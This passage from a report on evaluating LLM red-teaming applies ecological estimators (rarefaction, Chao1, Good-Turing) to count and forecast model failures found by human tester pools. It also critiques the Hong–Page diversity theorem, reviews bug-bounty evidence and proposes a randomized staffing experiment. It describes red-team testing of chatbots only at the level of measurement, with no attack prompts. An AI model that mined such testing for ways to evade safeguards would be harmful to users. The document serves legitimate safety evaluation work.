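*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures a "discovery rate", the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, which is close to what a developer needs. It separately measures whether a failure recurs in repeated trials. This matters because models answer partly at random, so a failure that only the new team found may be one that the old team's prompts could have triggered but happened not to.

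### Comparing samples of different sizes

A team that makes more successful attacks will usually find more kinds of failure, even if its members are no more varied. The same problem arises in counting species, and Gotelli and Colwell warn in *Quantifying biodiversity* that ecologists have not always allowed for differences in sampling effort. Rarefaction, a standard remedy, takes many random subsamples of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and averages the number of kinds found in them.

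In a hypothetical example, two pools of red-teamers, A and B, test the same chatbot for the same number of hours. Pool A makes 400 successful attacks that expose 120 distinct failures, while pool B makes 200 that expose 90. Pool A seems to have found a wider range of failures, but it also made twice as many successful attacks.

Suppose pool A found 40 of its failures once, 20 twice, 40 five times and 20 six times. If a failure appears k times among N successes, the chance that it survives a random cut to m successes is

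1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 400 and m = 200, the chance is 50% for a failure found once, 75% for one found twice, and 97% or more for the rest. On average, about 93 of pool A's 120 failures survive the cut, almost the same as pool B's 90. Pool A's successes were therefore about as varied as pool B's, and it found more failures mainly because it succeeded more often.

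When rarefaction is used to study recruitment, it is better to draw whole testers at random than individual attacks, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. Drawing testers would also show how much a pool's total depends on a few people. Rarefaction would also have made the language counts in PLACES easier to compare with those from the much smaller open contest.

### Estimating what a pool has missed

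Rarefaction compares what two pools found, but a developer also wants to know how many failures pool A missed. The Chao1 estimator, another method from ecology, estimates this from the failures that the pool found only once or twice, because failures found often provide little information about the missed ones. A large number of failures found only once suggests that the pool missed many others.

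If f1 is the number of failures found once and f2 the number found twice, the estimated number still unseen is

f1² / (2 × f2).

For pool A this is 40² / (2 × 20) = 40. The estimated total is then 160, and pool A has found about 75% of it. (The full formula also multiplies the unseen number by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of successes, but this makes almost no difference here.)

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) derives the formula by assuming that the number of times testers find each failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for rare, independent events. The number of failures found once should then be λ times the number never found, and the number found twice should be λ/2 times the number found once. Pool A found 40 failures once and 20 twice, so λ is 1 and the number never found should also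 be 40.

Chao1 is normally a lower bound because real failures aren't all equally easy to find. The failures found twice tend to be the easier ones, so they make the hidden failures seem easier to find than they are, and therefore fewer. In Schmitz and Rahmann's simulations, Chao1 was usually too low, often by a lot when the sample was small or many kinds were rare. It was too high for some mixtures of common and rare kinds when the sample held more than 40% of the population.

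Chao1 also assumes that people classify every item correctly and that finds are independent of one another. In *Saved in translation?*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how many medieval stories have been lost, counting each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They warn that two fragments of one text can look like two texts, which inflates the number seen only once. Reworded attacks can cause the same error in red-teaming. If pool A's organisers wrongly counted ten rewordings as new failures, f1 would rise from 40 to 50 and the estimate of unseen failures from 40 to about 62. Testers who share tricks also break the independence assumption.

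If no failure turned up exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero. For that case, *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* replaces f1² / (2 × f2) with f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs, for a week on software that reads image files, and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 exactly twice. Chao1 estimated that this was 77.6% of all paths, implying a total of about 6,400. After 24 hours the estimated share was about 98%, implying a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was too high and the 24-hour estimate too low, partly because this fuzzer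 changes its search in response to what it finds. Human testers do that too, so a developer should treat a single Chao1 figure as rough.

### What pool B added

Pool B found 90 failures, 35 of which pool A had already found, so 55 were new. To judge how much pool B added, the developer needs to know how many new failures another round with pool A would have found.

A related estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is useful here. The chance that the next success shows a new failure is about f1 / n, which for pool A is 40 / 400, or 10%. This chance should fall as the pool finds more. Another 400 successes would therefore be expected to add at most about 40 failures. A standard formula gives a more exact forecast for m further successes, with f0 as the estimated number unseen:

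f0 × [1 − (1 − f1 / (n × f0 + f1))^m].

With f0 = 40 and m = 400, the forecast is 25 new failures. If 100 failures were unseen instead of 40, the forecast would rise only to 33. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample size, and this forecast is exactly at that limit.

| Plan | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| Pool B alone | 90 |
| Pool A alone | 120 |
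| Pool A for twice as long | about 145 (forecast) |
| Pool A and pool B | 175 |

Pool B found fewer failures than pool A, but adding it uncovered about 30 more than doubling pool A's hours would have. Replacing pool A with pool B would be a mistake, because the developer would miss 85 failures that only pool A found in exchange for 55 that only pool B found.

If the budget can't grow, the choice is between all of pool A and half of each pool. Half of pool A's successes would show about 93 failures, so half of pool B would have to add more than 27 others for the mixed group to find more than all of pool A. That seems likely, since all of pool B added 55 to the longer list from all of pool A, but the developer should check by repeatedly drawing half of the testers from each pool.

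### Why a uniform pool can look finished

Suppose pool A keeps testing until only two failures have been found exactly once and ten have been found exactly twice. Chao1 would then estimate that 0.2 failures remain unseen, and the developer might reasonably stop testing. But if nobody in the pool can write Khmer, as in the example at the start of the report, the pool has no chance of finding failures that occur only in Khmer. Those failures are never among the ones found once or twice, so they don't affect the estimate.

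Böhme says explicitly that his estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, just as an ecologist's estimates from a net catch leave out animals small enough to slip through the mesh.

Kaur (2026) makes a related argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a testing campaign would find a given harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it would find the harm in 90% of both, or in neither, finding nothing leaves the odds unchanged. A team without Khmer speakers would find Khmer-only failures in neither. Kaur concludes that the gap between the two rates determines how much a test is worth, and that the attack success rate is only one of them.

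Pool B's 55 new failures suggest, but don't prove, that there are some pool A couldn't find. If pool A had exactly 40 failures left that it could find, at least 15 of the 55 would be ones it couldn't. But 40 is an uncertain lower bound, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 88 by the usual formula. Pool A might have had 100 hard-to-find failures left that it could find, and might eventually have found all 55 itself.

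An extension of Chao1 estimates how many kinds two collections share, including those missing from one or both. When Kestemont and colleagues applied it to French and Dutch chivalric stories, the results suggested that the surviving texts understate the overlap. Similarly, pool A probably hadn't yet found some of pool B's 55 failures, so the true overlap is likely to be larger than 35.

The developer may learn more from reading the 55 failures than from any formula. If 30 of them occur only when the request is in Khmer, and nobody in pool A can write one even with a translation tool, pool A could not have found those 30. The developer could then give pool A more time and see how many of the other 25 it finds.

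### The theory that diversity beats ability

People who argue for varied teams often cite a paper that Hong and Page published in 2004, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The paper distinguishes identity diversity (differences such as ethnicity, culture and training) from functional diversity (differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions), and its results concern only functional diversity. Hong and Page consider it plausible that the two go together, but note that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and trouble communicating.

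Hong and Page's simulation placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simple programs searched for high values. Each program checked points at three set distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When it got stuck, the next program in its group continued from that point, until no program in the group could find a higher value. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten programs that did best alone with a group of ten chosen at random.

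| Average value reached | Best performers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 programs looking up to 12 places ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 programs looking up to 12 places ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 programs looking up to 20 places ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best performers tended to use similar numbers and so got stuck in the same places. But the individual programs differed little in ability. In one run with 12 places, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

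Hong and Page also proved that, given a large enough supply of solvers drawn at random, a random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by some solver, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 article in a mathematics journal, Thompson argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction requires every solution to have a different value, and the proof then relies on copies of solvers. Thompson's example starts with six different solvers. Fifty random picks from the six will almost certainly include all of them, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together succeed. But the best 50 of 10,000 random picks are all copies of the best solver, and the theorem treats 50 copies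 as no better than one. Thompson points out that ten people painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm would.

She also repeated the simulation and got the same result. But when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the simulation shows a benefit of randomness rather than diversity. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

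Thompson's criticism seems right, and the theorem shouldn't be used to justify a hiring policy. The part about copies is still relevant to red-teaming, because testers who can't see each other's work sometimes repeat it. But the theorem assumes that somebody can always improve on a solution that isn't the best, and for red-teaming the dispute is over who can find which failures. Red-teamers also need to find many different failures, while Hong and Page's solvers look for one best answer.

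Functional diversity may not require a demographically mixed team. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that researchers trained in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, treated red-teaming as a problem of exploration, while those trained in language processing thought of it more as a classification task. Two computer scientists from the same city could therefore search quite differently, but they might both lack relevant cultural knowledge, such as which surnames indicate caste.

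### Evidence from bug bounties

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, provide real-world data on whether it is better to add new searchers or keep existing ones working. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs.

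Individual researchers quickly ran out of bugs they could find in a programme. According to the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a researcher's tenth bug was about 70 times rarer than a first bug within one programme, but only about 11 times rarer across all programmes. Researchers could often find more bugs by moving to different software, which suggests that they had found what their skills allowed in the old software rather than lost their ability or interest. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to put resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

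The data can't show how much of this pattern is due to new perspectives. Large or badly secured products may attract more researchers and also have more bugs. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how much time researchers spent, so they can't rule out that a researcher who stopped at three bugs left for a better-paid programme. In their simplest model, each new programme launch was associated with about one fewer report per month at each existing programme. The paper also gives two different figures for the most bugs one researcher found in a programme, 40 in the text and 400 in a caption.

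The study did not measure language, culture or profession, so even if newcomers do find more, they might be much like the people they join. The study therefore supports recruiting new people more directly than it supports recruiting different kinds of people. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) still described the benefits of these programmes as hard to quantify.

### An experiment that would answer the question

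Nobody can randomly assign a tester to have grown up in Phnom Penh, but an organiser can randomly assign different kinds of tester to teams. Suppose 36 teams each start with ten of a developer's usual testers. The organiser then randomly gives each team one of three additions:

| Five extra testers | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| More of the usual testers | How much extra effort adds |
| Usual testers with a translation tool and a brief written by local people | How much tools and instructions add |
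| Local testers with the same tool and brief | How much the people themselves add |

The outcome for each team is the number of distinct failures that the extra five testers found and the original ten did not. People who wrote the brief shouldn't be testers. Each tester would train for four hours and test for ten, on the same versions of the same models. At $20 an hour, paying the 540 testers would cost about $150,000, not including the cost of judging.

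With 12 teams for each addition, the experiment could still miss a modest effect. If failure counts among teams with the same addition have a standard deviation of about 10, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 failures. The same chance of detecting a difference of 5 would require more than 60 teams for each addition.

Judges shouldn't know which team or kind of tester produced an output. An answer in Khmer will sometimes suggest the source, but judges couldn't be sure, because both the usual and the local testers would have a translation tool. The same panel, including people who know the local norms, should judge every team, unlike in the 2024 Singapore exercise, where different people judged English and regional submissions. The organiser can mix in harmless answers in every language to check whether the panel is more lenient in some languages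 than in others. The people who decide which failures are duplicates shouldn't know the source either, because treating more of one team's findings as duplicates would lower its total.

The organiser should set severity weights before testing starts, because the choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose local testers add 30 mild failures and the usual testers add four severe ones. The local testers score higher, 30 to 20, if a severe failure counts five times as much as a mild one, but lower, 30 to 100, if it counts 25 times as much. Publishing the unweighted counts as well would let readers apply their own weights.

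No AI exercise in this report meets all these conditions. STAR comes closest to meeting the one on assignment, because Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted groups and outsiders attack the same model under randomly generated instructions. But the instructions named the harm, and the study compared success rates rather than distinct failures. The comparison group for PLACES worked in different circumstances, and the Singapore exercises had no group of outsiders.

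A developer with less money could run a smaller version during its next test by recruiting ten extra testers, five of the usual kind and five local. It would give both groups the same brief and hours, and keep their findings separate from the main team's. With only one group of each kind, a small difference between their findings would mean little, but a large one would be a good reason to pay for the full experiment.
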